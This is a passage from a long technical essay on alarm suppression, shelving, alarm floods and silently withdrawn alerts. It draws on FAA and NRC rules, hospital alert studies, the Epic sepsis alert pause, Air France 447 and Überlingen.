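| Shelving | The operator on shift | Who shelved the alarm and when, and a list of shelved alarms | When the time runs out, or earlier if the operator restores it |
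| Removal from service | Maintenance staff or managers | A written authorisation and a list of alarms out of service | When somebody puts it back |

A cockpit system that inhibits alerts by flight phase first identifies the phase, for instance from the aircraft's speed, height and landing gear, then checks each new alert against a list for that phase. The FAA recommends inhibiting an alert that could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response. For example, a message about a minor fault just before lift-off might lead the pilots to brake with too little runway left to stop.

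The alerting system can't recognise every situation. If a crew has to land with an unusual flap setting, a flap alert may sound even though the pilots chose that setting. The FAA therefore asks for a way to inhibit such an alert by hand, with a clear indication while it is inhibited.

One message can also replace several. When an engine shuts down, its generator and hydraulic pump stop too, and a single "engine shutdown" message can cover all three. Sometimes the combined message calls for a different procedure than the separate ones would. Pilots who lose two hydraulic systems need the procedure for losing both, so the FAA advises designers to inhibit the separate messages.

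Control rooms use similar rules based on the state of the plant. Low pressure may be a fault at full power but normal during startup, so the system hides the alarm until startup is over. When a tank's "very high" alarm goes off, its "high" alarm becomes redundant. The NRC calls it "suppression" if operators can still call up the hidden alarms on another display, and "filtering" if they cannot see them at all.

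Operators may use alarms that look redundant. After a reactor trip, they check many of the expected alarms to confirm that each system has responded properly. In a 1992 Electric Power Research Institute study, which NRC describes, one display left out the alarms that normally accompany a trip. Operators using it missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical panel of alarm tiles, although the two displays also differed in other ways. One operator still objected to leaving out the normal alarms, because their timing helps a crew understand what is happening.

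A time delay can remove some false alerts as well as unneeded ones. Suppose noise pushes one reading in 20 past the limit, and the aid waits for three such readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three readings will all be wrong is 1 in 8,000. The delay also makes real warnings later. If a tank is filling at one point a minute, the level rises half a point during a 30-second delay, but in a process 20 times faster it would rise ten points. A delay does not help with drift, because a drifted reading stays past the limit.

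Shelving lets an operator set an alarm aside for a limited time. A technician working on a tank's level sensor may set off the high-level alarm every few minutes. The operator could shelve it for an hour and watch the flow meters instead. Shelving can deal with false alerts that no designer foresaw, because the operator may have information that the system lacks, such as where the technician is working. But that information can go out of date. If the technician finishes after ten minutes and forgets to tell the operator, the tank has no high-level alarm for the remaining fifty minutes.

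An alarm that is removed from service does not come back on automatically. This suits a sensor that is waiting for a spare part, but an alarm that people no longer trust may also stay off for good. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of body-worn patient monitors, found 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some hospitals had disabled alarms or avoided using them because earlier experience had shown that they exhausted the nurses.

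### The US rule for airliner cockpits

The US rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, treats unneeded alerts and failed alerting systems differently. The FAA adopted the current approach in 2010 and explained it in a notice that shares its title with the FAA circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010). Under paragraph (d), designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones. They must also give pilots a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert if a failure of the alerting function caused it and it interferes with flying the aircraft safely.

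The attention-getting part is the continuous sound or flashing light. Airbus and Embraer asked whether the rule covered only this part or the whole alert, and the FAA replied that the rule covered only the part that may distract the pilots. A crew can therefore stop a false siren without removing the message that goes with it. The rule also requires a clear indication that the crew has suppressed an alert.

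The control for suppressing false alerts must not be so easy to reach that pilots could operate it by accident or out of habit. For ordinary alerts, the FAA accepts a lit switch that pilots reach forward and press to stop the sound or flashing. Pilots may press this switch so often that it becomes a reflex. If it also disabled faulty alerts, a pilot might disable a working alert before registering what it was about. At the other extreme, the FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to suppress a false alert.

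Under the circular, silenced sounds should also re-arm automatically, so that the crew hears the next fault. Manual re-arming is acceptable only if a clear indication in the pilot's forward view shows that the sounds are off. If pilots clear a message from the screen while the condition persists, they should be able to recall it.

Some commenters thought the rule demanded too much. EASA and the aircraft maker Cessna said that designers could not fully prevent unnecessary alerts. A manufacturers' association worried that "minimize" would set a moving target. The FAA kept both "prevent" and "minimize" because it wanted designers to consider prevention from the start, and it confirmed that it would expect more of them as methods improved.

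Airbus also asked for some flexibility in the requirement to remove an alert once its condition has ended, because the system may lack the data to tell whether it has. The FAA made no exception, saying that if the data are lost and the alert persists, pilots should usually assume that the condition persists. That guidance does not help when the loss of data stops the alert, as happened with the stall warning on Air France 447 at very low speed.

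The split in the rule makes sense given what designers and pilots can each know. A designer can predict years ahead which alerts will be useless during takeoff, but cannot rely on a failed alerting function to detect its own failure. The pilots may be able to tell from other instruments that an alert is false. Because they may also be wrong, it makes sense to let them silence the alert's sound without removing its message.

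### Alarm floods

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is the best-known example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. According to the NRC, more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes, and the operators had trouble telling the significant ones from the rest. They could end the distraction with a single button, but it stopped every sound and flashing light, including those for any important alarms.

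Later experiments tested how many alarms a person can handle. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated oil pipeline through ten scenarios. They were engineering and construction students who faced between one and 20 alarms in ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, co-written by a researcher from the university that ran the study. Response times were about the same at every rate up to ten alarms. At 20, the students were significantly slower, although less so when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time.

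A follow-up tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs at higher alarm rates. In Buddaraju (2011), *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that the operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate (15 alarms in ten minutes) and almost 26 seconds at the highest.

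At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who spends 26 seconds on each finishes 23 and falls seven further behind every ten minutes. A queue began to form at that rate, but the operators still took about the same time to answer high-priority alarms as medium-priority ones, by spending less time on low-priority ones.

When the professionals repeated part of the student experiment, their experience helped only at the higher alarm rate. They did about as well as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. Neither group had any other work to do, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to a safe target for a real control room.

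The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, advises fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset and describes more than 20 as hard to cope with. Honeywell (2005) cites a 2004 study which concluded that the limits of human cognition appear to support the target of ten. Chemical Processing calls the guidelines conservative, but reports that most consoles in one survey had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes.

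These results suggest that suppression could help a great deal. If a rule hid half of 30 alarms in a ten-minute period, an operator who needed 19 seconds for each of the remaining 15 would be busy for less than half of that time.

### Fewer alarms in a nuclear simulator

The NRC report on alarm processing (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) describes a direct test of this idea. Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators dealt with simulated plant faults using eight alarm designs. Each crew completed one simple and one complex scenario with each design, for 96 trials in all. The operators came from the Loviisa plant in Finland, and the simulator was at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

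The designs differed in how they displayed alarms and how many they showed. One level of processing removed messages that only reported status, alarms that didn't apply to the plant's current state, and alarms from brief fluctuations, which left about 50 percent of the original alarms. A stronger level also removed alarms that repeated what the operators already knew, which left about 25 percent. Some designs suppressed the unneeded alarms but let operators call them up. Others prioritised alarms by moving the unneeded ones to a separate screen, where they were listed without any sound.

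The researchers recorded the plant's condition and had an expert check off what the operators did. They also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators about the state of the plant and their workload. Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. Even removing three-quarters of the alarms made little difference. The alarm designs had no significant effect on the plant's measured condition and only a few modest effects on the other measures. Most of those effects depended on whether the scenario was simple or complex.

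O'Hara and colleagues concluded that the small effects were genuine because all the alarm systems were well designed, the control room offered plenty of other information, and the operators changed how they gathered information to suit each design. For example, when alarms became numerous, many operators stopped reading the message list and looked at the tiles instead. One said he stopped using the alarms once he had recognised the fault.

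The researchers thought it unlikely that weak scenarios or poor measures had hidden larger effects. But with only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its rules also mainly removed alarms that were true but unneeded, so it provides little evidence about suppressing false ones.

The results probably differ from those of the pipeline experiments because the operators had different tasks. The pipeline operators had to respond to the alarms, so each additional alarm meant more work. The nuclear operators had to manage the plant and could leave most alarms unread. Suppression may therefore help most in control rooms where alarms are the main source of information.

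The earlier studies reviewed by the NRC had mixed results. In one by Baker and colleagues, seven crews detected 81 percent of events that came early in a scenario and 51 percent of those that came late. Filtering out half the alarms had little effect. Fujita tested a system that used colour to separate important alarms from the rest. Nine crews found the first fault no faster with it, but they found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios. A crew busy with one fault may gain more from a less cluttered display than a crew still looking for the first.

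The preferences of the operators in the Halden simulator were clearer than their performance results. Ten of the 12 preferred the strongest reduction, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Ten also preferred suppression to prioritising. They found little of use on the low-priority list and worried that a colleague might be distracted by it or read the wrong list.

However, the operators wanted suppressed alarms to remain available in a list they could open, for example to check that a reactor trip was going as expected, rather than be deleted. Several feared that the stronger processing might remove something important, although they identified no such loss in the 16 scenarios. One said he favoured the maximum reduction only on the assumption that its logic was completely correct. They also opposed letting people change the level of processing during a shift, because a colleague who didn't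 know about the change might misinterpret the absence of alarms.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital alerts often appear while a doctor is ordering a drug, and the doctor can override an alert by dismissing it and going ahead with the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier review that found override rates of 49 to 96 percent for drug safety alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

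Doctors who override an alert and go ahead with an order may still act on the warning. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason physicians gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent), followed by that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). A hospital that switched off every alert with a high override rate could therefore lose some that still improve care.

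Each alert takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month, for a total of about 71 hours. That is just under five seconds per alert, which suggests that staff dismissed most of them almost at once. Alert fatigue may be the larger problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2025 or later, warns that overriding false alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss true ones. The FAA tries to prevent this kind of reflexive use of the control that suppresses faulty alerts.

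*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a hospital survey in which 76 percent of physicians said that alerts were helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their number and 55 percent admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital then removed two types of alert, for "powerful drugs" and "multiple prescriptions", which cut the total by about 13,000 a month. Prescribing did not change significantly after the removal.

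The result suggests that the removed alerts had not been influencing what physicians prescribed, so the hospital lost little by dropping them. It does not show that physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main benefit people expect from such a reduction. As in the nuclear experiment, a much quieter system had no obvious harm or benefit.

Recent studies show that override rates still vary greatly with the kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of these 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The rate was 60 percent for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only about 4 percent for those who had not. Clinicians may have treated earlier use as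 evidence that the drug was safe for that patient. If so, an aid that took earlier use into account could give fewer alerts that clinicians were likely to reject.

Alerts that are harder to bypass also seem to stop more of the prescriptions they flag. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent and reminders stopped 1 percent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difficulty of bypassing them explains only part of the gap. Making every alert mandatory would be dangerous, because some alerts are wrong. The review of prescribing alerts mentions one that was nearly impossible to bypass and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

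Some unwanted alerts come from mistakes in the rule that triggers them, and the remedy is to correct the rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several such alerts. One, about unverified medicines, appeared when physicians opened a form before the pharmacists had finished their part of it. Another, about suicide risk, used a patient's general list of diagnoses instead of the reason for admission. A hospital that suppressed these alerts would stop the interruptions but lose the warnings they were meant to give.

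### The sepsis alert that a hospital paused

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system, calculates a risk score from patients' records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused these alerts, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable.

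The alerts had been unreliable even before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model gave alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, or 67 percent. These figures imply a hit rate of 33 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.5, compared with 3.29 for the pump aid even with a noisy sensor.

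Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured what happened to the alerts when the pandemic began. They compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

| Measure, all 24 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

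The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But the cancellations cannot explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent.

More cases of sepsis would not fully explain the increase in alerts either, if the model's hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same. At the rates from the earlier study, the model would generate alerts for 18 percent of patients if 7 percent had sepsis, and for only 25 percent if half did. The comparison is rough because the earlier study counted whole hospital stays and the later one counted alerts per day. Still, it suggests the model was giving higher scores to patients with COVID-19, whether or not they had the kind of sepsis it was meant to find.

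Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy during the pandemic, so we do not know how many of the extra alerts were false. They point out that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because staff were short of time and hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, whereas COVID-19 is caused by a virus. The hospital had to decide what to do about the alerts without knowing whether they were false or correct but of little use.

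Pausing useful alerts can also lead to deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19 percent lower risk of death. That figure covers many systems in emergency departments, and is probably a poor guide to a model that missed two-thirds of cases on the wards. Wong and colleagues write that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes.

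When there is time to find out why an alert appears too often, correcting its rule or the way staff answer it may be better than pausing it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined a different sepsis alert in a children's intensive care unit. The alert appeared more than twice as often as staff wanted, and routine breathing treatments prompted about 15 percent of the alerts. It also kept returning until a nurse filled in a form correctly, so a mistake on the form produced more alerts. A team could fix both problems and keep the alert, but that takes study, and the Michigan nurses needed relief within weeks.

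Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals that use AI alerts must be able to assess them and switch them off quickly. A hospital could stop the alerts but leave the risk scores on a list for staff to consult. The nuclear operators wanted a similar arrangement for their suppressed alarms. However, busy staff might seldom open the list, and they would need to know that the alerts had stopped.

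## When advice disappears without notice

Operators who rely on an alerting aid assume that all is well while it is silent. This assumption is only as reliable as the aid. If a fault or a technician stops the aid without notice, operators will still take its silence to mean that all is well, even when there is a problem.

The pump aid shows how large the error can be. Suppose a pump has just run dry, and the chance of a damaged bearing is 1 in 10. If the aid is working, with its quiet sensor, and gives no alert, the chance falls to about 1 in 180. If the aid is off, the chance is still 1 in 10. An operator who doesn't know the aid is off therefore underestimates the danger about eighteenfold. If they knew, they could check the vibration readings.

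Operators are unlikely to learn this from experience. If the aid were off in 1 percent of such emergencies, silence would mean an average risk of only about 1 in 150. But outages may well coincide with the worst emergencies, because a power failure or a blocked sensor can disturb both the plant and the aid. If the aid were off in 30 percent of these emergencies, silence would mean a risk of about 1 in 28.

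A long silence can show that an aid has failed, but only if alerts normally come often. The reactor crew whose main alarm panel, or annunciator, locked up worked for over an hour without noticing. Suppose such a panel gives two alarms an hour on average, at random times. Even when it works, about 14 percent of hours will pass without an alarm, so one quiet hour is not suspicious. With an average of six alarms an hour, only about 1 hour in 400 would be quiet.

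Suppressing alarms makes it harder for a crew to notice that the alarm system has failed. If a rule cuts the alarms from six an hour to three, about 1 hour in 20 will pass without one, and the crew will take longer to suspect a failure. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, which makes long quiet periods even more common. A panel that rarely sounds therefore needs some other sign that it is working, such as a clock that stops when the alarm computer does. In July 2020, the NRC updated its general guidelines for reviewing control-room designs, adding guidance on how displays should help crews detect and manage degraded instruments and controls.

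### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the trouble began at 2:10:05 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings fell sharply and the autopilot disconnected.

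The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. One of them took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and hit the water at 2:14:28.

An A330's computers normally keep the angle of attack below the point where the wing stalls, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. After the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a mode without this protection. The pilots then depended on the stall warning, which comes on when the angle of attack passes a threshold. It is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket.

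If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. The stall warning then cannot sound. BEA says the rule exists especially to prevent false warnings. It makes sense when an aircraft is rolling slowly along a runway, but a deeply stalled aircraft can also produce speed readings below 60 knots.

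Bad speed data had already cut the warning short once. It sounded for about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. BEA calculated that it should have continued until about 2:10:15 and then sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and with all three probes iced up, the computers probably used much too low a speed. That would have raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack. The copilot who was not flying asked what the sound was, and BEA thinks he probably did not consider it relevant.

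The warning came on again at 2:10:51, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When it stopped, the angle was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It stopped because the speed readings had become invalid, even though the danger had grown.

The warning restarted ten times over the rest of the flight. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, some readings became valid and the warning came back. When he wrongly raised it, the readings became invalid again and the warning stopped. At least twice, he seems to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose.

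The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall and may not have changed the outcome. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, and BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft by the time the warning became intermittent. But the captain had returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, just before the warning stopped, and had not seen the stall develop. BEA concluded that the warning's repeated starts and stops made the situation more confusing for him.

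In recommendation FRAN-2012-051, BEA asked EASA to require a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low. It noted that severe icing or particles blocking the probes could disrupt speed readings on other flights too, and that a stall warning that was always available might help in those cases.

### The commands that came back

On the same flight, advice returned without notice. The A330's flight director, which guides the pilot with one bar for pitch and one for roll, needs at least two of the aircraft's three air-data sources to pass its checks. If fewer than two pass, the bars vanish and a red flag appears, but the flight director stays switched on and its button stays lit. Once two have passed for about a second, the bars return by themselves, and their target may have changed.

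On Air France 447, the bars vanished at 2:10:08 and then returned six times:

| Bars visible (UTC) | Duration | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | 4 s | Capture the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | 10 s | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | 1 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | 53 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | 6 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
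| 2:13:57 to 2:13:58 | 1 s | Not recorded |

The bars almost certainly did not start the climb. They had no target climb rate until 2:10:26, and by then the pilot's own inputs already had the aircraft climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute. The new target matched that rate, so the bars now supported a mistake he had already made.

The flight director bars may have made the climb harder to correct. Lacagnina (2012) recounts in *Sustained Stall* that the other copilot noticed the climb at 2:10:27 and twice told the pilot to go back down. BEA found that the pitch bar first showed a nose-down command, which the pilot's inputs matched. It then showed a nose-up command, and he did not push down enough to stop the climb. Later, the bars' target was a climb for 49 of the 54 seconds in which the stall warning sounded continuously, although only lowering the nose could have saved the aircraft.

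The bars also returned while some of the speeds were still wrong. By BEA's timings, both the left-hand speed and the standby speed were wrong between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36, so at least one of the sources that the flight director accepted must have been bad. Comparing the sensors gave poor protection because they shared a cause of failure, as in the A320 crash near Perpignan about six months earlier.

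BEA could not establish how far the pilot followed the flight director bars. The flight recorder had not stored the bars' positions, or the speed on the right-hand display, which the pilot was using. Investigators reconstructed the positions from other data, but for two of the early periods they could only set a limit on where the pitch bar had been. They also could not tell whether the crew noticed the bars appearing and disappearing, or read the small text showing the flight director's mode. After the stall warning began, the aircraft symbol on the pilot's display stayed close to the pitch bar, on average slightly above it.

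BEA judged that the flight director probably had some influence on the pilot's nose-up inputs, but it also gave other possible reasons for them. The pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he said he had an impression of speed and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have remembered a pitch angle of about 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning at takeoff, which happened to match the bars' guidance. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, is thus stronger than BEA's finding. In its recommendations, BEA says it is not certain that the crew followed the bars while the stall warning was active.

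BEA argues more generally that the bars' disappearance made them more believable when they returned. A pilot who has seen a display go blank when its data are bad can reasonably conclude that the data are good whenever it shows something. An aid that withdraws doubtful advice therefore needs a strict test for restoring it, because operators may trust the returning advice more than if it had never stopped.

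The emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch off the flight directors, and doing so would have prevented the bars from returning. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and the BEA found that crews in similar events had never applied the emergency manoeuvre. A designer who expects the operator to switch off bad advice is relying on a busy person to remember.

Unlike the flight director, the autopilot and automatic thrust could come back after disconnecting only if a pilot pressed a button. BEA thought that a similar step for the flight director would prompt crews to check its mode and whether its commands made sense. Recommendation FRAN-2012-047 asked EASA to require a review of how flight directors return, including when a crew should have to re-engage them. FRAN-2012-048 asked for a review so that the flight director's bars would either disappear or give suitable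 commands when the stall warning sounds.

Before BEA made its new recommendations in July 2012, EASA had banned one type of probe from the A330 and A340 and limited another to one of the three positions. In December 2010 it had also told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch suddenly. The flight director on Air France 447 had reappeared without a decision by the crew, after about one second of consistent speeds. EASA's measures did not change the logic of the flight director or the stall warning.

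### Alarms that other people knew were off

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for the airspace. Technicians were working on the control centre's computers, and the radar was running in a fallback mode without the visual alert that normally warns of a possible collision. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the controller on duty did not know this alert was missing.

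The Zurich controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and he first told the Russian crew to descend only 43 seconds before the collision. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded 32 seconds before the collision and nobody in the room noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert was working, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision. They repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but could not get through because the maintenance had also put the main telephone lines out of service.

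The missing alert was only one of several causes. The collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft gave compatible instructions, but the Russian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend when their own system instructed them to climb. Still, a controller who knew that the visual alert was off would have had a reason to watch the screen more closely or call the colleague back.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated it reported in 2004 that the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working shortly after 14:14 that day, and that the operators did not know. Servers that ran the alarm software and other functions then failed at 14:41 and 14:54. An automatic page alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted a server, but they did not warn the operators or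 check with them that the alarms were working again.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down, but the operators received no alarms. People outside the company phoned to report signs of trouble, but their reports did not match what the operators could see on their own system. Missing alarms can therefore leave operators uninformed and also give them a reason to doubt true warnings from other people.

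The operators and the computer staff did not discuss the failed alarms until after 15:40, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms stopped. Soon after 16:00, the failures began to spread out of control, and about 50 million people lost power. FirstEnergy had other problems that day, including trees that had grown too close to its lines, so working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. But they would have given the operators more time to reduce the load on the remaining lines.

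The technicians in Zurich knew that maintenance had taken down part of the system, and the computer staff in Ohio knew that servers had failed. Notifying them did not help the operators, who needed to know which of their own alerts had stopped and what they now had to check themselves.

### Missing readings and wrong readings

Operators who learn that a system has misled them may also trust it less. The NRC describes a study at Norway's Halden Reactor Project in which two professional crews worked with some indications missing and others wrong. The crews trusted the displays less after wrong information than after missing information.

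One explanation is that a crew that sees a blank field knows the reading is missing and can look elsewhere, while a wrong reading looks like any other until something contradicts it. A dead alarm panel is more like a wrong reading, because it can look exactly like the panel of a healthy plant. If this explanation is right, a designer who openly blanks a bad value may also protect the operators' trust in the rest of the screen.

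Results from two crews are weak evidence, however. If wrong and missing information had the same effect on trust, and each crew leaned one way or the other by chance, both would lean in the predicted direction one time in four. With five crews, the chance of all of them leaning that way would be about 1 in 32. With only two crews, it is also hard to separate the effect of wrong information from differences between the crews or the scenarios they faced. And a loss of trust is not necessarily harmful, since a crew may be right to trust a display less when it has just been wrong.

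### What an announced withdrawal costs

A clear notice prevents the false all-clear, but the operators still have to do the aid's work themselves. When the computerised emergency procedures failed in the simulator study that NRC describes, three people had to do the work that one had done before. Such a system can display the current step and the related plant readings. Without it, the crew has to find the right place in a paper procedure, read out the steps, look up the values and keep track of what remains to be done.

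That change would leave one person in a crew of four free for everything else, instead of three. The crews in the study coped with an early failure. A failure halfway through a long procedure would be harder, because the crew would also have to work out which steps it had completed and which conditions it was supposed to be watching. A crew that had used only the computer for ten years might need more time for each of these tasks.

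Loss of skill changes the break-even calculation. For the ship's officer in clear weather, the break-even point was 70 percent. Suppose the officer has relied on the aid for years and is now right only 65 percent of the time without it, instead of 80. If nothing else changes, the break-even point falls to 40 percent. If the officer has also become worse at catching errors, and is right only 30 percent of the time after wrong advice instead of 45, the break-even point falls only to about 54 percent. A designer who measures unaided performance by testing people who are well practiced will therefore switch the aid off too readily.

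Air France 447 also lost several aids that did announce their departure:

| Aid | What the crew could see or hear when it stopped | How it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | A loud alarm and a red message | A pilot presses a button |
| Automatic thrust | An amber message, with a chime while the thrust stayed locked | A pilot presses a button |
| Stall protection | A message that protections were lost | It did not return on this flight |
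| Flight director | The bars vanished and a red flag appeared | By itself |
| Stall warning | The sound stopped | By itself |

The autopilot's alarm prompted one copilot to take the controls at once. His task should not have been very difficult. BEA simulated the next 50 seconds without input from him and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. But his inputs were abrupt and much too large. BEA attributes their size to the shock of the disconnection, made worse by a lack of practice in high-altitude flight and by unfamiliar control behaviour.

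General experience did not make up for the missing practice. The two copilots had about 9,500 flying hours between them, but neither had been trained in manual handling or unreliable airspeed during actual flight at high altitude. They had practised the airspeed procedure in a simulator, but they knew the scenario, and it did not include the many messages that appeared on the night of the accident. After the crash, Air France added simulator sessions that covered high-altitude flight in the degraded control mode and a practice approach to a stall. An organisation that plans to withdraw an aid in an emergency has to provide this kind of training for as long as it uses the aid.

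Notices can also interfere with each other. In the 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the continuous stall warning, an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds. Meanwhile, the second copilot was reading out messages that reported lost functions without identifying their common cause. Several of the aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but each reported only the effect on its own functions. BEA's recommendation FRAN-2012-049 asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for such cases.

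Without such a warning, the second copilot had to guess which instruments to trust. He switched the flying pilot's display to a different source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, but the new one was still wrong, so the flying pilot had to wait longer for a correct airspeed.

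## Showing doubt instead of withholding advice

The second copilot on Air France 447 had to guess which airspeed reading to trust, and guessed wrong. A designer can make such guesses easier by keeping an aid's output on the screen and showing how much to trust it.

The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. The ship's officer in clear weather breaks even with an aid that is right 70 percent of the time, so accuracy is 80 percent with or without its advice. Now suppose the aid is right 90 percent of the time in half the cases and 50 percent in the other half, and displays a confidence rating that separates the two. If the officer ignores the doubtful advice, accuracy is 90 percent in the first half of the cases and 80 percent in the second, or 85 percent overall. But if the officer follows doubtful advice as readily as before, accuracy in the second half drops to 70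 percent and overall accuracy returns to 80. The rating therefore helps only if it changes what the officer does. Withholding the doubtful advice would also give 85 percent, without depending on the officer to discount it.

### Labels on plant data

In nuclear control rooms, the usual way to show doubt is to label the data. NRC staff review control-room designs against NUREG-0700, a set of guidelines that are not legally binding. Section 14.3 covers the source and validity of the information on the screens.

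The first step in showing doubt is to label each value as typed in by somebody, measured by a sensor, or calculated by the computer from other measurements. If the aid calculates a tank's inflow from its level, for example, the word "derived" beside the inflow would warn the operator that the two values may not be independent evidence.

The system should then check the data in real time where possible, before displaying them. NRC points out that averaging a failed instrument with working ones can hide the failure. If two level sensors read 60 percent and a third has failed and reads zero, the average is 40 percent, which is a believable level for a tank.

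Each value should carry a quality label, such as "valid", "invalid" or "unvalidated". The individual sensor readings should also be available, for example on a separate page, so operators can trace the problem when a check fails. NRC took this advice from criteria it published in 1981 for a display of a plant's most important safety readings.

Unvalidated data are the hardest case, because the system has no evidence for or against them. NRC keeps them on the screen because trained users may still find them helpful, which is sound when the check is missing for an ordinary reason. If a technician has taken one of two level sensors away for repair, the other is as reliable as before, and blanking it would remove a reading that is very probably right. The remaining sensor deserves much less trust if a fire has just destroyed the first. The label would be the same in both cases, so its value depends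 on whether the operator knows why the check is missing.

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, published in January 2026. It lists updates to several sections, but none to the section on degraded conditions beyond general changes to wording and format.

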